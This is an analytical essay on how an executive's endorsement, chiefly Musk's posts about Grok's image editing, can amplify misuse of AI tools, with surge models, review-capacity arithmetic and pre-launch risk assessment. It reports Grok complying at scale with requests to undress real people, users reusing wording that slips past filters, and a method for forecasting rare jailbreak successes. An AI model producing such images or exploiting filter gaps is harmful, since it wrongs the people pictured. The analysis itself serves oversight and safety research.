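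Attention is also a poor measure of demand. *Association Between X/Twitter and Prescribing Behavior During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that tweets mentioning hydroxychloroquine rose 28-fold, from 9,124 a day before the pandemic to 254,770 on 5 April 2020. But over the whole study period, 38% of the tweets mentioning the drug were negative and 10% were positive. If an executive's post about a new AI feature has a similar effect, many of the people discussing the feature will be criticising it.

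The evidence on purchases is weaker than the headline increase of 200% suggests. Niburski and Niburski estimate that Amazon sales rose by only 10 for a book about azithromycin, 50 for a herbal product and 30 for texts about a chloroquine compound, which are substitutes rather than the drugs themselves. *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, a review, provides a better comparison. It reports that sales of the actual drugs rose especially in media markets that had voted more heavily for Trump. As in Brazil, supporters seem to have responded more. But Trump's voters may also have been more likely to watch Fox News, which was promoting the drug before he did.

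### Suicides after reports of a celebrity's death

Researchers have studied imitation of famous people most extensively in the case of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined 31 studies of suicide rates before and after media reports of a real suicide. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* summarises their findings that suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting, and that suicides by the same method rose by 30% when the reports named the method. The evidence is strongest for reports about celebrities.

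These studies compare a population with itself at an earlier time, and their weakest assumption is that nothing else changed. Daily data make this assumption easier to accept. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, examined South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within one day of the reports. A slow change such as a recession could hardly produce that timing. People also reacted more strongly to the deaths of celebrities of their own gender, and some copied the method.

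The separate estimate for the reported method helps to distinguish instruction from other effects. If the reports had only coincided with a general rise in suicides, all methods should have risen by about the same percentage. In a population that normally has 100 suicides in a period, 20 of them by the reported method, a 30% rise in that method means 26 deaths, and a 13% rise overall means 113. Deaths by other methods would rise from 80 to 87, or about 9%, so copying the method could not explain the whole increase. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different sets of cases.

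Some people who copied the method might otherwise have died by another, so the 30% can't be treated as a net increase in deaths. An AI company would face the same problem in interpreting a rise in misuse of its tool after a post by its leader. Some of the new misusers might have switched from a rival's tool, and the misuse the company had to handle would then rise by more than the total harm.

The 13% is an average, and the effect varies between reports of suicide. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* reviews research on both harmful and protective effects. The Papageno effect is the idea that stories about people who coped with a crisis can prevent suicides. An executive's post may likewise reduce misuse if it shows a safe use or makes the limits clear.

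### Twitter after Musk's purchase

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, after proposing to loosen its moderation. This is the closest parallel to an AI company's owner signalling fewer limits, because he controlled the product whose users heard the signal. It also shows how people react to such a signal before the rules change.

Within hours of Musk's takeover of Twitter, users were posting slurs to celebrate, according to The Journal (2022). The Network Contagion Research Institute, which monitors online extremism, reported that use of one racial slur over 12 hours was nearly 500% above its previous average. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022) cites the institute's post, which also said that people on the forum 4chan were encouraging others to spread slurs. Fortune (2022) repeated a Bloomberg figure of 1,300% for one slur.

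Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety, replied that the company's policies had not changed and that an "organized effort" was trying to make people think they had. Engadget's *Twitter was targeted by a coordinated trolling campaign following Musk takeover* (2022) quotes him as saying that just 300 accounts had posted more than 50,000 tweets with the same slur. He said nearly all of the accounts were inauthentic. Twitter removed 1,500 accounts and, according to Roth, nearly eliminated views of the content.

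If Roth was right, the burst is weak evidence of how many ordinary users took Musk's arrival as permission. His arrival may still have had an effect, since the trolls chose that moment to test the limits. So few accounts were responsible that Twitter could stop much of the burst by banning them.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets at some point between 1 October and 29 November. The share of hate in their daily tweets quadrupled right after Musk bought Twitter, then fell but still tended to exceed the highest levels of the month before. This selection method probably exaggerates the jump. If hateful tweets surged in late October, the sample will include many users who joined the surge, and their earlier behaviour will look mild by comparison.

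Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, avoided this problem by sampling posts instead of users. They collected English posts containing slurs from five random five-minute windows each day, filtered them with software that scores toxicity, and compared them with posts containing common words such as "thing". The estimated number of hateful posts per week rose from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 afterwards, a 50% increase that lasted until at least May 2023. The comparison posts rose by 8%. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled, while homophobic posts rose by about a third and racist posts by about two fifths.

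The trolling campaign cannot explain this rise. The 50,000 tweets that Roth described are more than 15 times Hickey and colleagues' weekly estimate for all hateful posts after the purchase, so they would have produced an enormous spike in October 2022. The largest spike in the data instead came in April 2023, during a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Twitter had presumably deleted most of the campaign's tweets before the researchers collected their sample.

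The 50% rise in visible hateful posts could reflect more hateful posting, less removal by moderators, or both. The number of visible posts equals the number written multiplied by the share that moderators leave up, just as the number of harmful outputs equals misuse load multiplied by the compliance rate. If moderators had removed 40% of hateful posts at first and 10% later, the visible number would have risen by 50% with no change in what people wrote. Most of the company's staff left in the month after the purchase, so less removal is a plausible part of the explanation. Hickey and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause.

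However, the timing gives some support to the idea of permission. Hateful posts began to rise just before Musk took over, and Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules. A similar reaction occurred in April 2022, when Twitter accepted his offer. *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover* (2022) reports that one politician's account, which had been gaining about 1,600 followers a day, gained 51,405 the day after the announcement, 70,584 two days later and 6,743 on 1 May. Republicans generally gained followers and Democrats lost them. Some conservatives suspected that Twitter had lifted hidden restrictions, but people joining or leaving in response to the news could have produced the same pattern. If users react to expected changes, a comparison that starts on the day of the change will miss part of the effect.

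Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were continuing to fall. Hickey and colleagues had no data on views from before he bought Twitter, so they used likes, which correlate fairly well with views. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Likes per hateful post rose by only 13%, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of hateful posts. For likes on ordinary posts, the paper gives an increase of 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%.

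Barrie compared retweets of 961 existing Twitter accounts close to far-right networks with retweets of 933 others. All of the accounts had paid for the blue verification badge in November 2022. After Musk bought Twitter, retweets rose by 70% for the first group and 28% for the second, even after adjusting for how much they tweeted. Barrie attributes the difference to sympathetic users joining or becoming more active, though he notes that he could not separate this from any boost that Twitter's ranking algorithm gave to right-wing accounts. The account holders may also have been unusually enthusiastic about Musk's arrival, since they had all paid his company for a badge.

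### How far Musk's posts travel

Musk owns the system that determines who sees his posts, so he partly controls his reach. In February 2023, a research team collected two versions of the same people's Twitter feeds, one arranged by Twitter's algorithm and one in chronological order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that the algorithm amplified Musk far more than any other account.

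*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) reanalysed these data for 376 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Musk appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their algorithmic ones, a rise from 25% to 48%. The US president's account, the second most prominent, fell from 74 feeds to 68. Because the comparison is between two feeds for the same person, differences between audiences cannot explain the gap. The algorithm may still have been responding to people's interest in Musk, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone gave him special treatment.

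The weakest assumption is that those two weeks were typical. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) mention reports that about 80 engineers worked to boost Musk's posts after President Biden's tweet about the 2023 Super Bowl outperformed Musk's. The feed data begin the day before that game, so they may capture an unusually strong boost.

Accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted also gained visibility in the algorithmic feed. This is a correlation, but it is relevant to his laughing replies to Grok's bikini pictures, because each reply may have shown the picture to more people as well as signalling approval. If an executive's post doubles misuse among the people who see it, then by the previous section's formula, raising the share of users who see it from 25% to 48% means the post multiplies total misuse by 1.48 instead of 1.25.

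Graham and Andrejevic looked for a later change in Musk's reach. Using a statistical test for sudden shifts, they found one around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump for president, and then compared his account with those of other prominent political figures:

| Measure | Musk's increase | Other accounts' increase | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.52 times |
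| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.24 times |

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports a difference of about 6.4 million views per post. The comparison assumes that Musk and the others would have gained attention at the same rate without a change to the algorithm. This is doubtful, because someone tried to assassinate Trump that same day and Musk endorsed him shortly afterwards. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt and that its comparison of parties set Republican commentators against Democratic politicians.

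In that second comparison, the Republican accounts received extra views, but retweets did not differ significantly by party. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that X's limits on data access prevent them from showing that anyone changed the algorithm. Public interest in the endorsement could explain much of what they found.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran test accounts on X for six weeks during the 2024 election and found that about half of the posts in users' timelines came from accounts they did not follow. Musk's follower count, which Fortune (2024) put at roughly 203 million, is therefore a poor measure of how many people see his posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment, found that the algorithmic feed increased engagement with the platform.

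### Size, delay and duration

| Event | What people did | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accepted Musk's offer | Followed one politician | From about 1,600 to 51,405 new followers a day | Next day; mostly faded within a week |
| Musk took over Twitter | Posted a racial slur | Nearly 500% | Within 12 hours; Roth called it short-term |
| Musk took over Twitter | Posted hate that stayed up | 50% | Began just before; lasted at least seven months |
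| Trump praised hydroxychloroquine | Searched for it | A clear peak | Same day; subsided later in 2020 |
| Trump tweeted about Muslims | Posted new messages about Muslims | 33% | Same day |
| Trump tweeted about Muslims | Committed hate crimes | From one to about two | Peaked after two days |
| Bolsonaro dismissed COVID-19 | Distanced less, spent more | Distancing fell relative to other places | Spending rose immediately |
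| Media reported a celebrity's suicide | Died by suicide | 13% on average; 16.4% in South Korea | Within one day in South Korea |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some measure a single event and others an average over many. The slur figure also counts posts, and a few people can write many of them, while each suicide is a different person. Researchers and journalists are more likely to report on a statement that seems to have had a large effect.

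Even so, the effort, money and risk that each act involves help to explain the differences. A search takes seconds, is free and commits nobody to anything, so people who are merely curious or think the leader is wrong will search too. A purchase requires money and an available product, and hydroxychloroquine usually requires a prescription as well. A hate crime requires hostility, a target and a willingness to risk arrest, so few people are close to committing one. That may be why the effect was stronger in counties that already had hate groups, and why it took two days to peak.

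An example can have very little influence on an act as grave as suicide. As calculated in the previous section, the same push multiplies rare behaviour more than common behaviour. Under the normal distribution used there, raising misbehaviour from 30% to 50% takes a push of 0.52 standard deviations. If one person in 10,000 would otherwise die by suicide over some period, raising that rate by 13% takes a push of only 0.03 standard deviations. A rare act can therefore increase by only a small percentage if the example barely changes people's willingness to do it.

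Asking Grok to undress someone on X is about as easy as running a search or posting a slur. The request is free, takes seconds and can go directly under the victim's photograph. The user needs no skill and, in early January, had little reason to expect punishment. If only ease and risk mattered, requests should respond to an endorsement within hours and could multiply several times over. Unlike a search, though, the request is public and wrongs a real person, which should deter some people who are only curious. Slurs after the Twitter takeover are the closest match, because they are also free, public and aimed at people.

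How long a surge lasts is harder to predict. Following and searching surged and then subsided, while visible hate on Twitter stayed high for months under an owner who favoured lighter moderation. It is unknown whether requests to Grok would have subsided or stayed high, because X limited the account's image generation to paying users eight days after Musk's bikini picture.

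## Models of how a surge spreads and strains safeguards

The size and length of a surge depend partly on whether each request leads to others. If people asked Grok for edits only because they had seen Musk's picture, requests should have dwindled as his post got older. If they also copied each other, requests could have continued long after people stopped seeing the post. Researchers model this kind of feedback with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. They use it to study earthquakes, epidemics and sharing on social media.

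### Requests that inspire other requests

*A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) divides events into immigrants, which arrive independently, and offspring, which earlier events trigger. For an image tool, an immigrant is a request prompted by something other than an earlier request, such as an executive's post or a news report. An offspring is a request that someone makes after seeing an earlier one. Let μ be the number of immigrants per day, and let n be the branching ratio, the average number of further requests that one visible request directly inspires.

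The μ outside-prompted requests inspire nμ more, those inspire n²μ more, and so on. If n is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the daily total settles at

μ(1 + n + n² + …) = μ / (1 − n)

With μ = 17,500 and n = 0.5, the total is 35,000 requests a day. If μ doubles to 35,000 and n rises to 0.93, the total becomes 35,000 / 0.07 = 500,000, about 14 times as many. Doubling μ alone would produce only 70,000 requests. Conger and colleagues' totals show a similar 14-fold rise, from 35,000 to 489,000 images a day.

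Many other pairs of values fit just as well:

| Outside-prompted requests per day (μ) | Branching ratio (n) | Total per day | Share inspired by other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245,000 (14 times as many) | 0.50 | 490,000 | 50% |
| 87,500 (5 times as many) | 0.82 | 486,000 | 82% |
| 35,000 (twice as many) | 0.93 | 500,000 | 93% |
| 17,500 (no change) | 0.965 | 500,000 | 96.5% |

In the first row, the whole rise comes from outside pushes such as Musk's posts, and in the last, all of it comes from users copying each other more. The total doesn't show which is right, but the difference matters for the remedy. If Grok's pictures had been private, nobody could have copied them and the total would have fallen to μ. That would have halved the volume in the first row and cut it by more than 96% in the last.

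The branching ratio also depends on the filters, because people mostly copy requests that worked. If Grok fulfils 90% of misuse requests and each resulting picture inspires 1.03 more requests on average, n is about 0.93. If the compliance rate drops to 81%, n drops to about 0.83 and the total number of requests falls by more than half. The earlier calculation found that if Grok was already complying 90% of the time, looser filters could have raised harmful outputs by only a ninth, but it assumed that the number of requests would stay the same. With copying this strong, a move from 90% to full compliance would push n above 1.

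When n is above 1, each generation of requests is larger than the last and the volume grows exponentially. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, notes that the total stays finite over any limited period, and that many real systems seem to go through such phases briefly. An analyst who assumes a constant n will miss these phases. In Sornette's simulations, n was 0.65 except for a short period at 1.35, and a constant-n model typically gave an estimate of 0.96. With an estimate of 0.93 for Grok, n could likewise have been above 1 for a few days.

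### Telling copying from an outside push

The timing of individual requests provides information about what prompted them that the total number doesn't. Requests copied from earlier ones tend to follow them after a typical delay, while the timing of requests prompted by outside influences doesn't depend on earlier requests.

The delay before people copy a picture also limits how fast copying can build up a surge. In the simplest version of the model, the volume approaches its new level over a period of roughly the average delay divided by 1 − n. With an average delay of one day and n at 0.94, that period is about 17 days. Grok's surge was much faster. If μ only doubled, the average delay would have to be about two and a half hours for the volume to climb towards 600,000 images a day and add up to 4.4 million in nine days. That is plausible on X, where people can reply to a picture as soon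 as they see it. The times of Grok's public posts would help to check it.

An analysis of those times that assumed a constant μ would probably exaggerate the copying. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) applied the model to artificial data in which no event triggered any other and only the outside rate changed. The estimated branching ratio was about 1, although the true value was zero. An analyst could therefore conclude that users had caused the surge by copying each other, even if Musk's posts had caused all of it directly.

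Sornette's remedy is to test whether a change in n, a change in μ, both or neither best fits the data. In simulations where only the outside rate surged, this method wrongly reported a period with n above 1 less than 1% of the time. About 2,000 requests during the episode would give it an even chance of detecting an n of 1.05, and Grok posted that many images in about five minutes at its peak. A wrong assumption about the delay is a harder problem than a shortage of events, because it can make an outside surge look like copying.

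Repeat requests by the same person are another problem, because the model counts them as offspring too. At least 45% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were a user's second or later. If these repeats had come soon after each user's first request, the model would have estimated n at about 0.45 even if nobody had copied anyone. An analyst could reduce the problem by counting only each user's first request.

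### The shape of the rise and fall

Daily totals can also help distinguish outside shocks from word of mouth. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) introduces the idea with two sets of internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian disaster of December 2004 and then slowly declined. Searches for a Harry Potter film grew for some time before its release and declined almost symmetrically afterwards.

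Crane and Sornette then examined daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or varied at random. The other 500,000 or so had bursts in which views declined in proportion to 1/tᵖ, where t is the time since the peak and a larger p means a faster decline. They sorted the bursts by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day and found a different typical p in each group, close to what a Hawkes model with long delays predicts.

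| Kind of burst | Growth before the peak | Busiest day's share of the total | Typical p | Nine-day total after a first day of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little copying | Very little | 80–100% | 1.4 | 1.3 million |
| Outside shock, much copying | Very little | 20–80% | 0.6 | 2.5 million |
| Word of mouth | Substantial | Up to 20% | 0.2 | 4.1 million |

The last column applies each rate of decline to Grok's peak volume, counting the first day as t = 1.

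If Musk's picture had acted as a single outside shock, Grok's output should have stayed near its old level through 30 December, jumped within hours of the post on 31 December, and started to fall within a day or two. If users had mostly copied each other, output should have climbed for days before the post, shown no jump on 31 December, and declined slowly afterward.

The published totals don't fit a single shock. Even with a lot of copying, a shock that brought 600,000 images on the first day would have produced about 2.5 million in nine days, but Grok posted more than 4.4 million. The busiest day's share also suggests there was more than a single shock. Its nearly 600,000 images were about 13% of the total from the nine days before and the nine days after Musk's post, which is within the word-of-mouth range.

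Grok's image volume rose too steeply to be explained by the kind of word of mouth seen on YouTube. With a p of 0.2 on both sides of the peak, Grok would already have been producing about 400,000 images a day a week before the peak, or about two thirds of the peak volume, but it averaged about 35,000 a day before 31 December.

A better fit would be several outside pushes in quick succession, each of which users then amplified by copying. Musk posted repeatedly, the "edit image" button was new, and press coverage began on about 2 January. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which models the popularity of online videos, argues that most online items reflect a continuing mix of outside stimuli and internal reaction. Repeated pushes would also spread the images over more days, so the busiest day's share is weaker evidence.

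The comparison with YouTube is loose, because people may watch a video weeks after hearing of it, while they probably send Grok a request within hours of hearing about the feature or not at all. X's restrictions also cut short the natural decline in requests, which best distinguishes the three kinds of burst.

The start of the rise can still be measured, but the two main counts disagree about it. Conger and colleagues write that interest in Grok's image editing "exploded" on 31 December, when Musk shared his bikini picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates it to 29 December and connects it with Musk's announcement of the button. If the Center is right, the surge started before Musk shared the picture, though an earlier post of his may have helped to start it.

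### Broadcasts and chains

Popular things often spread in fewer steps than the word "viral" suggests. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) contrast two extremes: broadcast, in which many people take something up directly from one source, and viral spread, in which each person passes it to only a few others through many rounds of sharing.

They measure where a case falls between these extremes by linking each person to whoever they got the item from and averaging the number of links between every pair of people. In a pure broadcast, the path between any two followers runs through the source, so they are two links apart and the average is about 2 however many people take part. Long chains give a higher average.

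Goel and colleagues traced about a billion posts and reposts of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. They needed this many because only about one item in a thousand became moderately popular, and about one in a million became a viral hit. Some popular items spread by broadcast, some through chains of reposts, and others through every mixture of the two. But the average number of links between any two people who shared an item was usually low, even for the biggest items, so popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest broadcast.

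*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, an earlier study of seven online services by Goel, Watts and Goldstein, found that chains of referrals were extremely rare. Even in the largest cases, most people were often one step away from one of a few dominant individuals.

These findings make the explanations for Grok that rely most heavily on copying less likely. In the branching model, the average request is n / (1 − n) steps from an outside prompt, which is one step when n is 0.5 and about 13 when n is 0.93. An average of 13 would be very unusual by the standards of Twitter in 2012. A more typical pattern would be thousands of people directly copying posts from a few large accounts, of which Musk's was the largest.

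However, these studies mostly counted people who passed on a link or adopted a product. Grok's users created something new with each request and published it under a stranger's post, where that person's followers could see it. This may allow longer chains. X's feed now also shows people many posts from accounts they don't follow, which gives chains more ways to spread.

X could settle this by recording which Grok picture each user had last seen before making a request. The surge was a broadcast if most had last seen Musk's, and a chain if most had last seen one requested by another ordinary user. Outsiders have no such record, but they can see the times of Grok's public posts. Chan, Lai and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in *The Message or the Messenger?*, which studied petitions on the Obama White House's website. They could see when people signed but not who had persuaded them,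 so they developed measures of person-to-person spread based only on the timing of signatures. The same approach could work for Grok.

### Rare failures at high volume

A surge makes rare failures more likely even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose a system has a probability p of producing some especially dangerous output in response to any one request, and that the requests are independent. The chance of at least one such output in Q requests is

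1 − (1 − p)^Q

If p, the probability that a request causes a failure, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% a day at 35,000 daily requests and 39% at 489,000. Over nine days, the chance is 27% at the lower volume and 99% at the higher. On average, a failure would happen about once a month at the lower volume and every two days at the higher.

Requests to a public tool are probably not independent, because people may reuse wording they have seen get past the filters. If each request directly prompts an average of 0.93 others (n = 0.93), it leads to about 13 more on average when indirect ones are counted, so one public failure could become a cluster.

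The formula also requires an estimate of p, but a test of 1,000 requests will usually find no failures if the true rate is one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a method that addresses this problem. Language models generate answers partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses once might occasionally succeed if repeated. The method estimates each prompt's probability of success, for example by running the prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to estimate how high they would go in a larger set.

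The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in those highest probabilities. In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. A tenfold increase in prompts has therefore shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 prompts should have about a 0.2% chance of success and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test in which no prompt worked would thus predict that the best of 100,000 would work about once in 60 tries. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results instead of using two points.

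The researchers tested the new forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A simpler statistical model underestimated the worst prompt's probability of success 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

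Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were less accurate. They covered up to 500,000 requests, about the number of images Grok generated on an average day of the surge. Even with 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler model. Such forecasts can help show whether a risk is negligible or serious, but they are too imprecise to separate risks of similar size.

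The method takes the number of requests, Q, as given, so the company must forecast it separately. In the invented example, if the company expects 35,000 attempts, the best prompt should have about a 0.7% chance of success. If an endorsement brings 489,000 attempts, that chance rises to about 4.5%. A company that tested correctly but planned for the lower volume would underestimate the risk about sixfold.

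The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after launch as in the test. The paper suggests using past requests or a small trial to make the assumption more realistic, but it did not study changes in the mix of requests, and it notes that attackers may adapt. An executive's risqué example can change what people ask for as well as the number of requests, so a popular new phrasing could make the original forecast obsolete.

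### Predicting the size of a surge

Nobody can forecast Q accurately for a single post. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many retweets a link would get, using only information available before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets that 51 million users posted in February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

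The models were judged by R², the share of the variation between tweets that a model explains. The tweet's content alone explained less than 5%. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the user's average number of past retweets raised this to 42%, or 48% for the tweets with the most complete data, and further information hardly helped. Even with an R² of 48%, the typical error is 72% as large as it would be from predicting the average for every tweet.

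Better data might not improve predictions much. Martin and colleagues simulated the spread of posts in an artificial network where they knew everything in advance. Predictions could be much better there, but accuracy dropped quickly when posts varied more in appeal or when the researchers' knowledge of that appeal contained small errors. In a different simulation, *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011) explained 32% to 46% of the variation in how far a choice spread, depending on the type of network.

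One reason is that small early differences can grow. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this by setting up several copies of an online music market and assigning listeners to them at random. When listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, the same song could become a hit in one copy and fail in another. The branching model is similarly sensitive. Raising n from 0.50 to 0.52 increases the total by only 4%, but raising it from 0.93 to 0.95 increases the total by 40%.

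Martin and colleagues predicted how many people would pass a post on, not what people would do after seeing it. The weak effect of content in their work and the evidence that Musk's bikini picture mattered more than his family photo can therefore both hold. A company may be able to predict an executive's usual reach from his past posts, but it would still need to judge separately what his example might lead people to request.

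Averages are much easier to predict than single cases. Martin and colleagues note that an earlier model explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, yet its predictions almost perfectly matched the average results for groups of similar tweets. A company with records of many endorsements could therefore estimate how often one leads to a tenfold surge, even if it can't predict which ones will.

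Forecasts also improve greatly once a surge has started, because early success tends to continue. Martin and colleagues call using such early data "peeking" and exclude it, since they wanted to know what is predictable in advance. A company may learn more about Q from the first hours after a launch than from months of planning, if somebody is counting requests and can act on the number.

### Human review and other safeguards

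A surge overwhelms human review more easily than any other safeguard. If pictures arrive at *a* per hour and reviewers can check *b* per hour, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* pictures every hour while *a* is larger than *b*.

Genevieve Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), gives a realistic arrival rate. Suppose the rate before the surge was one fourteenth of that, or about 480, and that the company always had ten reviewers on duty who each checked one picture a minute. They could check 600 an hour, which was more than enough before the surge. During the surge, the backlog would grow by 6,100 an hour and reach 146,400 after one day. A picture that arrived at the end of that day would wait about ten days for review.

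If arrivals then returned to 480 an hour, the reviewers would have 120 checks an hour to spare. Clearing the backlog from that day would take 51 days, and clearing the backlog from a nine-day surge would take more than a year. To keep up from the start, the company would have needed 112 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 470 people working 40-hour weeks.

Automatic screening can reduce the work. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, a model selected 2,643 of 50,041 conversations for human review. At one a minute, checking these would take one person 44 hours, compared with 834 for the whole set. But the number selected still rises with the amount of misuse, and it rises faster than total volume if the share of misuse also grows. Reviewers also can't simply work faster, because some cases are hard to judge. Three researchers who labelled the same 200 conversations sometimes disagreed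 about whether a picture showed a real person or was sexual at all. Fontana and colleagues used a single reviewer for the main set to expose fewer people to disturbing material.

Slow review can also add to the surge, because pictures that stay up continue to prompt new requests. Suppose the average delay before someone copies a picture is two and a half hours, as in the earlier calculation. If the company removes a picture after one hour, the picture will have prompted only about a third of the requests it would have prompted if left up. After ten hours, it will have prompted 98% of them. With a ten-day backlog, removal still matters to the person in the picture but does almost nothing to slow the copying.

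A company has a limited number of trained people to handle victims' complaints, investigate accounts, report to the police and fix the filters when users find wording that gets past them. It can hire more staff, but a surge like Grok's peaks within days.

Automatic filters can handle more requests as long as the company has the computing power, which it needs anyway to make the images. But they stop a fixed percentage of misuse, so harmful outputs still rise in proportion to the misuse load. Limits on each user's requests hold down r and affect heavy users most, but the total can still rise as more people join in.

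A daily cap on all images limits harmful outputs regardless of how many people arrive, but it also turns away harmless users, and more of them as the surge grows. Keeping edits of other people's photographs private until the person pictured agrees would be more selective. It would not affect requests prompted from outside, but it would remove most of the public examples that users copy, so it would help most when n is high.

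The effect of such measures may take time to appear in daily totals. In South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, Sornette estimates that transmission in hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, before new cases peaked. Image requests probably follow each other within hours instead of days, so the lag should be shorter. But a company that estimates n as well as counting requests could still learn sooner whether a new restriction is working.

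## What risk assessments count before launch, and the case for adding endorsement

A company can prepare for a surge of misuse only if it considers, before launch, how many people might attempt it. xAI assessed Grok's risks in advance, and the Canadian inquiry quotes from that assessment. The quotations give an unusual view of how the company thought about the volume of misuse.

### Demand in the companies' own assessments

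In a privacy impact assessment, a company works out how a product could affect people's privacy and what to do about it. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI wrote in its assessment of Grok that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its filters, xAI relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in. Anyone who wanted more would need an account, which xAI could ban.

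This safeguard works best against a small number of determined abusers. It reduces r, the number of requests per person, but only for people who haven't logged in, and everyone who tags @Grok on X already has an account. Banning abusers one at a time also works poorly when there are many, as there were on X.

The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered the risk that many users would generate sexualised deepfakes if the safeguards were too weak. xAI rated the periodic generation of such images as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. Because the assessment left out the number of people who might misuse the feature, it could not account for any effect of promotion on that number.

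xAI also didn't assess the public @Grok account separately. It told the Commissioner that "no necessity arose for a separate assessment", because the account processed no new data and only gave people another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner replied that the effect on privacy was different, because anyone with access to the thread can see what @Grok makes. The difference matters for demand too, because public pictures can prompt further requests.

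X Corp.'s privacy assessment was out of date. It covered Aurora, the image model xAI introduced in December 2024, but X Corp. did not add the stronger Grok Imagine until March 2026, about eight months after its release. In the updated assessment, X Corp. cites its response to the December surge as evidence that its incident protocol works. The Commissioner disagreed, noting that more than ten days passed between the start of the crisis protocol and the main technical restrictions.

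X's yearly risk reports under EU law don't cover Grok. Vergnolle adds that they treat protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access controls. In one report, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item". Because the reports don't cover Grok, they would not have included a forecast of its popularity.

Other documents described earlier come closer to including a demand term. OpenAI's governance framework accounts for the scale of severe harms, though the company's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 leaves out how often people will attempt misuse. The cybersecurity risk model comes closest because it includes the number of attackers and how often each one tries. An assessor could adjust either number for promotion. The adjustment might be small for cyberattacks, since skill and the prospect of profit probably limit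 the number of attackers more than publicity does. Using an image editor takes no skill, so the number of people who feel like trying it matters much more.

### What the law requires before a launch

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, at least once a year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

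Neither article mentions a chief executive's posts, but the probability of mass misuse is hard to estimate without some idea of how many people will try. Article 34 also requires platforms to consider their recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees) and how quickly and widely illegal content could spread. X's recommender system helps determine how many people see Musk's posts. The Commission could therefore ask X, under existing law, to assess the reach of its owner's promotions.

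A recent case against Meta suggests how closely the European Commission reads these reports. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission faulted Meta for not properly assessing the "severity and probability" of scam advertisements. It also said that Meta had not sufficiently assessed specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and that evidence suggested the company had failed to learn from experience. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply. If the Commission applied the same standard to X, it could point out that users had been asking Grok to undress people since May 2025.

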